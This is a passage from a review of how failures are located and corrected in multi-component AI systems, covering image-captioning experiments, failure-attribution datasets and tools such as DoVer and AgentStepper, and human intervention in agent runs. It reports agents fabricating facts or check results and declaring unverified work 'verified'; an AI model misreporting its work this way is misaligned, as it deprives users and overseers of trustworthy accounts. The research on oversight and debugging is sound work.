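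The components are also *entangled*, meaning that the effect of one depends on what the others do. The blender is one example. Another is a photograph of a horse, where the detector's list included the word "horse" both before and after the correction. The language model assigned the scene too low a probability and produced no sentence that described it, so no change to the list would have helped. Correcting either of two entangled components alone may achieve nothing, even if correcting both would achieve a lot.

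Finally, a correction can make the result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call *non-monotonic error*. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and workers removed it from the list. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it then produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original caption.

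The detector's totals are similar. Correcting objects alone raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, while correcting both objects and activities raised it only to 68.0%. Correcting activities alone lowered it to 57.1%, because the language model turned some of the right verbs into nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

These differences amount to 11 and 7 captions out of 1,000, and raters often disagree, so chance could account for both. The researchers also report that some corrections slightly lowered the ratings of captions that were already satisfactory. This is weak evidence that the corrections did harm, because the researchers chose those captions for their high first ratings, some of which were high by chance. A second set of raters would probably have scored them lower anyway. The teddy bear example is better evidence that a correction can backfire,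 but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Perfect corrections and real repairs

A person who corrects the detector's list is simulating a detector that makes no mistakes, which no engineer will be able to build. The gains in the table may therefore be larger than a real repair can achieve.

Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect corrections by feeding only some of the workers' changes back into the system. They did this in part by testing different kinds of change separately. Removing wrong words from the detector's list brought the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding missing words brought it to 58.5%. A developer who can improve only one should therefore work on false detections. But they didn't test what happens when only some of the detector's mistakes, say half, are fixed.

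Using a random half of the corrections wouldn't settle the matter either, because real improvements aren't spread at random. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from two camera images, and others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the distance model differently reduced its error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21, but the scores of two car detectors that used its estimates fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and from 33.6 to 32.8, on a scale from 0 to 100. Given the true distances, equivalent to a perfect human correction, the same detectors scored 68.1 and 55.5.

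With the perfect correction, the first detector's potential gain was 28 points, but the real improvement lowered its score by one point. The new model had become better at short distances and worse at long ones, and most cars are fairly far away. A one-point drop might be due to chance in training, but it appeared with both detectors and under both of the researchers' scoring methods.

Wu and colleagues divide the avoidable error of a later model into three parts:

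avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The *upstream error* is the error that would remain even if the best possible model used the earlier model's output. The *approximation error* arises because the later model's type is too simple to make full use of that output. The *estimation error* arises because the later model learned from a limited number of examples. An improvement to the earlier model makes the whole system worse when it raises one of these errors by more than it lowers the others.

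The fault with cars was probably upstream, because the detectors had lost information they needed. The fault with pedestrians was further downstream. Changing the distance model lowered one pedestrian detector's score from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test included only people within 20 metres, where the new distances were better. The detector had also been trained on people further away, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers trained it only on people nearby, the same change raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

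Retraining the later models, which Nushi and colleagues did not do, therefore does not guarantee that improving an earlier component will improve the system's final output. An imperfect correction would be more useful if it copied the repair that engineers have in mind. If they expect a new detector to do better only on common objects, they could feed in only the workers' corrections to common objects.

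Human corrections can also underestimate how much a better component would help. The workers who corrected the language model could only delete sentences, while a better model might have written the missing sentence about the horse. The 1.5 points therefore reflect the value of filtering out bad sentences and are a poor guide to the value of a new language model. The detector had a similar limit. Its vocabulary didn't include the word "guitar", so the system could never write a proper caption for a photograph of someone playing one.

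### The conditions under which a system fails

A developer can use averages over 1,000 photographs to decide which component to work on, but not to identify which photographs cause trouble. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) reused the captions, ratings and corrections from the earlier study to identify those photographs. Their method, Pandora, combines what people see in a photograph with what the system recorded about it.

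Pandora first sorts the photographs into topics, such as kitchens or snowboarding, by the objects in them. The list of objects can come from the workers or from the detector. Within each topic, it then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts whether raters will find the caption satisfactory. The questions can be about the content of the photograph ("Is somebody standing?") or the state of the components ("Was the detector confident about the words in the caption?"). Developers can follow a branch of the tree and look at the photographs at its end.

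Comparing the workers' list of objects with the detector's suggests that the detector often reported baseball where there was none. Captions were satisfactory for 80% of the photographs in which workers saw baseball, but for only 63% of those in which the detector reported it. The detector also reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, though only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of its cat reports were false.

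The trees produced more specific rules. When the detector reported both baseball and a kite in a photograph, the caption was usually wrong. Captions for kitchen photographs often failed when somebody was standing. The people in those photographs really were standing, but raters preferred captions about what people do in kitchens, such as cooking, so the developers wouldn't have found the fault by looking for wrong words.

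On average, the trees for separate topics predicted the raters' verdict correctly 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the data. A single tree for all photographs managed 60% to 71%. Part of this difference comes from the topics themselves. Since every vegetable caption was satisfactory, a tree for vegetables can be right every time without having learned anything. The fairer comparison is with someone who always guesses the more common verdict for the topic. For the trees that used workers' descriptions of content, it looks like this:

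| Topic | Satisfactory captions | Always guessing the more common verdict | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboarding | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| Kitchens | 59% | 59% | 77% |
| Men with phones, ties or hats | 46% | 55% | 68% |
| City scenes | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Trains | 77% | 77% | 78% |
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trees added a lot for snowboarding and kitchens and almost nothing for trains. The 30 topics had only about 33 photographs each on average, so some of the rules may be due to chance.

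Trees that used only the system's own records predicted failures at least as well as trees that used workers' descriptions. A system could therefore flag doubtful captions as it produces them, such as when the detector's confidence in the caption's words is 0.92 or less. People must still rate the captions the trees learn from.

Pandora finds conditions that correlate with failure but may not cause it. The false kite might spoil the caption, or kites and bad captions might both be more common in cluttered photographs. Replacing the component's output can show whether it caused the failure. In one photograph from the earlier study, workers replaced a false "kite" on the detector's list with "umbrella", and the caption became satisfactory.

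Cabrera and colleagues, whose Deblinder tool groups users' failure reports, point out that Pandora can only find failures it happens to group together when it sorts the data. Users can describe subtler problems in their own words, including ones that don't appear in the test photographs.

### Applying the method to agents

Nushi and colleagues require the system to have separate components whose inputs and outputs people can read. They also require information to flow forward through the system without looping back, though it may branch.

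A language-model agent meets these conditions only in part. Its tools and harness are separate from the model, but planning, judging and writing all happen at once inside the model. Nushi and colleagues suggest that designers redraw the boundaries between components wherever people can read what passes across them. A developer could, for example, treat the choice of whom to message as a component and have a person make it. But that person would need the same information as the model, whose input may be 100,000 tokens long, and nobody will read that much for five cents.

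The agent's loop is a harder problem. In the captioning system, a corrected list affects only one caption, but when a person corrects an agent's action, the agent gets different results, takes different actions and may never reach the steps that somebody had planned to correct next.

One way to deal with this is to have a person do the same job at every step while the agent runs. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tried this with a web agent that worked in two stages. It first described its next action in words, such as clicking a button labelled "Find Your Truck", and then had to find that button among the hundreds of elements on the page. On 90 tasks on live websites, the agent completed 37.8% when it did both stages itself and 51.1% when people did the second stage.

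People were supposed only to work out which element the agent meant, not to improve its plan. The 44 tasks that still failed with their help must therefore have had some other problem, most likely in the plans. The difference of 12 tasks is too small to give a precise estimate of the benefit, but people's help also raised the share of correct single steps by 20 to 32 percentage points in tests on recorded web pages. The benefit was larger for longer tasks, in which one wrong click can spoil everything that follows. The model is long out of date, so the experiment is useful mainly as evidence that the method can work in a loop.

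It also shows why the agent has to keep running after each correction. The agent with human help completed only 13.3% of tasks when scored against recorded pages, because only the recorded sequence of actions counted as correct and most tasks can be done in several ways. On real websites, though, somebody had to watch every action so that the agent didn't place an order or change a user's profile.

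Researchers who want to test an agent's parts in every combination usually leave people out, since *n* parts give 2^n combinations. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a benchmark that replaces an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting with alternative versions in all combinations. It then credits each module with its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory:

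φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the agent's score when the set of modules S is in place, and the sum covers every set that leaves out module i. The result is the average gain from adding module i across all possible orders of adding the modules. If two modules add nothing separately but 20 points together, each is credited with 10 points.

A module can also have a negative value. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent parts, using a small model. On 100 school mathematics questions, the agent scored 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 24% when it also had memory and planning. Planning lowered accuracy by nearly six points on average. The 43% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many combinations tested on few questions. Even so, adding parts evidently doesn't always help, just as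 correcting a word list can make a caption worse.

Running every combination takes a lot of computation, so *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes calculating credit from the trace of a single run. The method traces the content of the final answer back to the agents that produced or changed it. Under standard conditions, its results match the Shapley value. But it doesn't change any part of the system to see what happens, so it is closer to careful inspection than to the test with crowd workers.

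Shapley values from repeated tests have a different limitation. Like the captioning results, they are averages over many tasks, so a developer who learns that planning usually hurts performance still doesn't know why one agent renamed its own account.

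## Finding where an agent's run went wrong

To explain a failed run, someone has to read the trace and find the step that caused the failure, which researchers call *failure attribution*. Even experts find this slow and often disagree, partly because "the step that went wrong" can mean several things. Yet the usual argument for keeping a human in the loop assumes that people can do it if they have the records.

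### The decisive step

Most later work starts from the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave for teams of agents that take turns. They write τ for a run and Z(τ) for its outcome, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t* of a failed run. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and let the later actions adjust to the change. Call the new run τ^(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

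Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

A run can contain several mistakes that meet this condition. The *decisive step* is the earliest of them:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0 }

Suppose a team of agents has to find the price of a return train journey for two people. A one-way ticket costs 40 euros, so the right answer is 160.

| Step | What happens | What would happen if somebody corrected only this step |
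|---|---|---|
| 2 | The web agent opens the page for the wrong city, and goes back in step 3 | The run would still fail, because the agent would still misread the fare in step 5 |
| 5 | The web agent takes 40 euros to be the return fare | The run would succeed |
| 6 | Another agent multiplies 40 by 2 | There is nothing to correct, since the arithmetic is right |
| 7 | A checking agent confirms that 2 × 40 is 80 without opening the fare page | The run would succeed if the checker looked up the fare |
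| 8 | The team answers "80 euros" | The run would succeed |

The first mistake is in step 2, the decisive step is step 5, and the symptom appears in step 8. Correcting step 7 or step 8 would also fix the answer, so the definition has to specify the earliest step where a correction would do so.

The definition is vague about how much may change after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing unrelated mistakes, correcting any mistake would lead to success, so the first mistake in any run would be decisive. If it doesn't, a run with two unrelated fatal mistakes has no decisive step, because correcting either one leaves the other. Such runs are common. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 34 had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

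Other papers define the decisive step differently. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest failure from which the agents never recover, which in the example is again step 5. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If it was the checker's job to catch misread facts, the run was still recoverable at step 5, so the decisive step is step 7. The first definition would lead a developer to improve how the web agent reads pages and the second to improve the checker, and both repairs are sensible.

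### How hard people find it

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files or calculations. Software assembled the agent teams for 126 of these runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. These runs have up to 130 steps.

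Three experts on AI agents divided the runs among themselves and recorded which agent was responsible, at which step and why. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful ones until all three agreed, then checked each other's work. The task is difficult partly because an annotator has to find out what an agent could have known. For instance, if a web agent fails to find some information, the annotator has to visit the same websites to see whether it was there.

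Barke and colleagues' annotators took about as long, at 22 minutes per run. They spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 failed runs, including runs of a customer service agent and of a system that deals with faults in cloud services.

Chen and colleagues measured how far annotators agreed before discussing anything. They used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that would be expected by chance:

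α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose annotators name different steps in 32% of comparisons, and would do so in 90% if they picked steps at random with the same overall preferences. Alpha is then 1 − 0.32/0.90, or 0.64. In a set of 220 failed runs, Chen and colleagues reported this alpha for the decisive step and 0.72 for the responsible agent. The annotators therefore agreed much more than they would have by chance, but they still disagreed often.

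Discussion doesn't necessarily produce labels that other people accept. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and doubted the labels of 14, some for more than one reason:

- In nine runs, the agents had given up on one plan and started another, so there were several attempts with a potentially fatal mistake in each.
- In five, agents shared the blame. In one run, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a button that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
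- In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step.

### One label or several

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to insist on a single answer about where a run went wrong. The researchers recruited three experts through the freelance website Upwork, after technical interviews and trial annotations, to review 289 runs independently. For every step, the experts decided whether it had contributed to the failure and, if so, explained why and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two experts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to search the web first, while the other accepted starting with code.

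In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them, rather than making the experts reach a consensus. Developers should start with a step that all three experts marked, because a step marked by just one may be a mistake only under that expert's idea of how to do the task.

The case for a single label is partly practical, since developers have to start somewhere and researchers need a right answer to calculate an accuracy score. Some evidence also suggests that clear definitions produce agreement. When three of Barke and colleagues' annotators labelled the same 30 runs, their average agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha that compares two people at a time. However, Barke and colleagues present this as a sign that their nine categories of failure are clear, so it may be weak evidence of agreement on exact steps. For example, two people can agree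 that an agent misread a tool's output but disagree about which misreading caused the run to fail.

Some disagreement also comes from missing information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They reran one of these cases to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. Collecting three expert opinions on the original record would not have supplied those inputs. When experts have the full trace and still disagree, the ranking is more useful than a forced consensus because it shows the developer several places to improve the system.

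### From the first fault to the failure

Wang and colleagues studied what happens between a fault and the failure it leads to, using 88 runs from Who&When and seven from another public collection. In each run, they identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, then followed the resulting error through the run.

The faults tended to occur early, at a median of 18% of the way through the Who&When runs. The wrong result typically appeared 5.5 steps after the fault, but in one run it appeared 126 steps after. In 42% of all the runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had the information it needed. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

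In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure occurred. An agent acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 60 of them (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but didn't use it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and acknowledged it but carried on regardless in the other 19. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

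Noticing a problem rarely helped the agents. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan based on the same false assumption that had ruined the old one.

These results are encouraging for people who read traces after a failure because the traces often contain the evidence they need, though Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people would find it. The results also show that knowing the symptom isn't enough. Of the 95 runs, 44 included a faulty check by an agent that was supposed to verify the work. The underlying fault was a bad decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in another 16, and a garbled handover between agents in six, so a developer who knows only that "verification failed" doesn't know what the checker should have looked at.

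Wang and colleagues compared the origin of each fault with the step that Zhang and colleagues' annotators had labelled as decisive. The two were the same in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 runs the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the false assumption that the labelled step was based on. A developer who repaired only the labelled step might leave that assumption in place. In the other 11 runs the origin came later, and in most of those the annotators had labelled an error that the agents went on to repair.

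A language model made all these judgements, which weakens them. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each trace and filled in a 38-field form, following a written protocol. Wang and colleagues don't report checking its answers against those of human annotators. The 72% figure is probably the least reliable, because a reader who knows that a run failed can easily find warning signs in hindsight. The sample was also not random and left out the longest traces.

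The positions of the faults have better support because they can be compared with human labels. In the short runs, the step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of the human label 66% of the time, while a random guess in a run of nine steps would be that close 31% of the time. The figure for the long runs was lower, at 45%, but it is better evidence because a random guess in a run of 33 steps would be that close only about 9% of the time.

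### Crashes that the labels don't show

One of Wang and colleagues' results doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. They noticed that many Magentic-One runs ended the same way, so they searched the raw text of all 184 Who&When runs for that ending. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, which stopped the team. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

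Zhang and colleagues' annotators attributed four of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the web agent. Each label had to name an agent, so the annotators could not record a crash. Someone using the labels to decide what to repair would not learn from them that nearly half of these runs had ended in a crash.

However, the labels aren't necessarily wrong, because a run may have failed long before the filter stopped it. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. The content filter didn't intervene until step 51, so their annotators blamed the earlier error. Barke and colleagues labelled a random sample of 44 Magentic-One failures from Who&When, and named a safety filter or an access restriction as the critical failure in only nine (20.5%). Since 45% of all the Magentic-One runs ended with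 the filter, many of them had probably gone wrong before it stopped them. But nobody can tell from the logs whether those teams of agents would have recovered if the filter had let them continue.

### Asking a language model to find the step

At more than 20 minutes per run, people can examine only a small share of failures, so researchers have tried to give the job to language models. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o:

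- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it sees a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. In runs of more than about 90 steps, the three methods almost never found the right step.

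The answers were more useful when combined. All three methods correctly identified the web agent as the member of Magentic-One that the annotators blamed most often. A developer could therefore learn which agent to work on from individually unreliable answers. But the annotators blamed the web agent for many of the runs that ended in a crash, so their ranking may be partly wrong.

These scores are now out of date, and the test itself caused some of the difficulty. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the steps of Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps in the log and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. GPT-5 found the labelled step 53% of the time in the 15 runs whose labels Ma and colleagues trusted, but only 7% of the time in the 14 they doubted. In and colleagues blame the poor results mostly on the assumption that each failure has one right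 answer. They found that when models answered several times, their answers matched the range of expert opinion well. But answering several times gives a model more chances to match one of three experts, so this is easier than picking the one step to repair.

Barke and colleagues tried to improve the model's answers by giving it evidence. Their tool, AgentRx, writes checks based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, the rules the agent has to follow and the trace. Each check has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. For example, if a shopping agent looks up T-shirts and tells a customer that 11 options are available, AgentRx can write a check that counts the available options in the tool's response. AgentRx logs every violation with the evidence for it, and a language model uses this log and the trace to choose the critical step.

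The table compares GPT-5 with and without this help.

| Kind of run | Failed runs | Median number of steps | Right step, GPT-5 alone | Right step, with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Faults in cloud services | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

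The high scores for cloud services mostly reflect how short those runs are, since a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time. The gain for Magentic-One is fewer than two runs. Each AgentRx score is the best of several configurations that Barke and colleagues tried on the same runs, so the method would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The clearest improvement is in customer service, where the agents have a written policy that AgentRx can turn into checks. In its cheaper mode, AgentRx costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for GPT-5 alone.

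AgentRx's evidence can also mislead. In the run with the missing PDF, the stop at step 51 was a real violation, so AgentRx reported it, and the model wrongly identified the content filter as the cause.

Chen and colleagues tested how the contents of a trace affect a model's ability to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. The model could search through the trace. When it had everything each agent received, a description of the system, and the right answer to the task, it identified the agent 65.9% of the time and the step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. With the full records, letting the model also rerun the system from a suspected step raised the scores only slightly, to 66.7% and 33.3%. Developers who want to trace failures should therefore start by recording what every agent was given.

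The models in these tests have since had several successors, which may well do better. But if a tool is right about a third of the time, a developer has to check its suggestions before changing anything.

### Testing a suspected cause

The most direct check is to change the suspected step and run the task again, much as Nushi and colleagues did when they replaced a component's output with a person's. DoVer, Ma and colleagues' method, does this automatically for teams of agents:

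1. A language model splits the failed run into attempts, each of which starts when the agents make a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model suggests which step went wrong and why.
3. It turns the suggestion into an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions to another agent.
4. The system restores the run to that point, makes the edit and continues from there. It does this three times because the agents may act differently each time.

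DoVer counts the suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents follow the edited instruction in at least two reruns, DoVer compares the team's progress with its progress before the edit. Clear improvement partly confirms the suspicion, and little or no improvement refutes it. Any other result is inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

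| Tasks | Attempts tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, all of the easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

AssistantBench and GAIA are collections of questions for AI assistants. In one of the refuted cases, the model's hypothesis was that the web agent had been unable to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again. Someone who had only read the log might have believed the explanation and wasted time trying to fix the web agent's search.

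A suspicion could also be confirmed by luck, because an agent that fails once may succeed the next time without any help. Ma and colleagues had to rerun the 57 Who&When tasks to get records they could replay, and this time the agents solved 5 of them without any edits. If each rerun has a 9% chance of succeeding, at least two out of three will succeed about 2% of the time. The confirmed share of 15% to 16% is well above that, although agents will succeed by chance more often on easier tasks. Luck may explain more of the results on the GAIA tasks, which are easier, since the agents solved 19 of those 45 on the first attempt.

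Even when a successful edit isn't due to luck, it only shows that the run could have been saved at that point. A helpful instruction can make up for another agent's earlier mistake, and Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each rescue the same run. This may be enough for a developer, but it doesn't show which agent caused the failure.

People were most useful with the inconclusive cases. When Ma and colleagues read them, they found that the web agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or process PDFs, so it could not follow some good instructions. After they fixed both problems, DoVer's edits solved three of the previously inconclusive tasks.

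DoVer only works if the system saves its complete state at every step, and the published Who&When logs don't contain that state. Replaying a run is also much safer in a test than in live use, where the agents might send the same email or place the same order again.

### Debugging tools for people

Programmers have long used debuggers to pause a program, run it one step at a time and change values along the way. Several recent tools let people do similar things with agents.

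With AGDebugger, a 2025 tool for teams of agents, a developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the team again from there. A branching diagram shows where the new run differs from the old one. Ma and colleagues built part of DoVer by adapting AGDebugger to work without a person. AGDebugger itself is slower, but it lets the developer use their own judgement about what to change.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for agents that write software. It shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the harness and the language model and the other between the harness and the tools. A language model summarizes each message in one sentence, and the developer can open the full text. AgentStepper can pause the run before or after any model request or tool call, and the developer can then edit the model's input, its reply, the choice of tool or the tool's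 output. A third panel shows changes to the code the agent is writing after every tool call. Adding AgentStepper to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in a study of AgentStepper. Six used the tool, and six read the ordinary logs in a code editor. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run. They then examined two failed runs, with 12 minutes for each to find the bug in the harness that had caused the failure. One participant in the AgentStepper group already knew the buggy agents, so Hutter and Pradel excluded that person from the bug-finding results.

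| | Ordinary logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Correct answers on the two bugs | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

AgentStepper hardly improved people's understanding of what an agent had done, but it seems to have helped them find bugs. One bug kept the agent's repairs from reaching the code, even though the agent's tool reported success each time. Participants using AgentStepper could see that the code hadn't changed, which was very hard to discover from the logs. As with the justifications discussed earlier, people benefited most from information they didn't already have.

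Hutter and Pradel describe the difference as statistically significant for both bugs, but the samples are too small for much confidence. For each bug, one of the six people using the logs found it, compared with three of the five using AgentStepper. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in five. Combining the two bugs lowers this to about one in 20, but that calculation treats two answers from the same person as independent. The researchers also loaded recorded runs into the tool, so the study didn't test whether pausing a live agent and editing its messages helps people find faults.

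Both of these tools examine one run at a time. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares several runs of the same task. Because agents are unpredictable, some runs succeed and others fail, and a successful run shows what the failed ones could have done. The runs are hard to line up because two of them may reach the same point using different agents and tools in a different order.

Yan and colleagues met five developers of agent systems every two weeks for six months to find out how they dealt with this. The developers first compared what the agents had found out by a given stage of each run, and only then looked at how they had found it. InconLens therefore divides the task into *information nodes*, points at which the agents have obtained something they need. "Extracted the database schema" is one such node, whether an agent wrote a program to extract the schema or read it from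 a file. A language-model pipeline suggests the nodes, and the developer can make them broader or finer. The developer then looks for the node where the runs diverge and opens the original messages behind it.

Yan and colleagues evaluated InconLens with a case study and interviews with experts. These can show whether developers find the tool useful, but not how often they identify the right step with it or how long that takes. Successful runs also differ in ways that don't matter, so a divergence is only a suspected cause that the developer has to test.

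## Correcting a failure and checking that the correction holds

A developer who has found the step that went wrong still has to make a change and check whether it worked. The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop assumes that corrections remove the failure, break nothing else and last. Some corrections affect a single run, while others change the answers everyone gets.

| Correction | What changes | How long it lasts | What it can break | Who can do it |
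|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or take over a run | That run | Until the run ends | Work left half done | The user |
| Edit the plan | The rest of that run | Until the agent finishes or makes a new plan | Later steps that relied on the old plan | The user |
| Undo the effects | Files, accounts and records the agent altered | Until an agent does the same thing again | Work that other people have since built on them | The user, or whoever runs the affected system |
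| Change instructions or stored memory | Every later run that uses them | Until someone changes them again, or a new model responds to them differently | Tasks that worked under the old wording | Users for their own agents, developers for everyone's |
| Repair the harness or the servers | Every run of the product | Until a later release undoes it | Other features | The product's developers |
| Withdraw a model version | Every answer from that version | Until the company releases a replacement | Improvements that came with the version | The company that serves the model |
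| Retrain the model | Its behaviour in general | As long as that model stays in use | Any ability, however unrelated | The company that trains the model |

### Stepping in during a run

Users of web agents often step in when the agent is stuck in a loop, do a few steps themselves and then let it continue. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) also describes people who stopped a run early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly in tasks they'd already had to repeat. Others discovered what they wanted only by watching the agent work. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent picked the wrong one.

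People seem to rarely take over the work completely when an agent runs into difficulty. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who had worked with agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each task. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76.0% moved forward because a person stepped in and 23.0% because the agent recovered alone. Most often the person added context or clarified the requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They took over the work in 0.7%. People may remember their own rescues better than the agent's, and nobody knows how many of these difficulties the agents would have overcome without help.

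Editing a plan works best before the run starts. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), most of the 12 people who did the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks edited the agent's plan beforehand to add their preferences. Edits during the run had mixed results, and one participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

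*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a tool that lets people edit an agent's work one step at a time. With an ordinary agent, many participants hesitated to send a correction because they feared the agent would redo everything and break the spreadsheet. They felt more in control when they could edit individual steps.

### How much the help adds

Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much a user's help raises task completion, but with a language model playing the user. On 162 questions from the GAIA collection, Magentic-UI alone completed 30.3%. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it completed 51.9%, or 35 more questions, and Magentic-UI asked that user for help in only 10% of the tasks, about once in each. A simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no extra information raised completion to 42.6%.

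Mozannar and colleagues call these gains a lower bound because real users can step in whenever they like, but that is doubtful, since few real users have a written solution at hand. The system also relied on the informed simulated user for the final answer in 18% of tasks, about 29 questions, so some of the gain came from the simulated user's answers rather than from the agent doing better after a correction.

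Atla, which sells tools for finding agents' errors, reports a small test of human feedback in *AI agent failures in DA-Code* (2025). People commented on a GPT-4o agent's steps while it worked on customer service and data analysis tasks. The agent's completion rate rose by nearly 30 percentage points, to between 80% and 90%, whereas comments from other language models added little. Precise comments worked best. For example, when the agent failed to sort fighters into weight classes, a person pointed out that the weights had two decimal places, and the agent corrected its boundaries. But Atla chose tasks it knew to be solvable and doesn't say how many, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work.

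To steer an agent, people first have to understand what it's doing. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface in which a user can interrupt an agent, rewrite its task or hand the work to a stronger model. Eight participants answered questions about recorded runs faster with AgentGUI than with an existing dashboard (an average of 90 seconds versus 145) and more accurately (93% correct versus 80%). The researchers didn't test whether AgentGUI helps people steer live agents better.

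One experiment tested an automatic manager, a language model that audits unfinished work and tells the agent what is missing. The agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. With one audit, the agent using a 4-billion-parameter model completed 39 of 50 runs (78%), up from 22 (44%). However, only unfinished runs got an audit and a second try, so the completion rate could not fall. Some agents might have finished after a simple message to continue. The scoring also checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right.

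Advice can also do harm. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examined tasks that agents solved without advice but failed with it. In nearly all of them, the researchers confirmed from the known solution that the advice was correct, but the agent didn't manage to follow it. Advice could also distract an agent with a secondary problem, such as how to set up its software.

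### Agents that correct themselves

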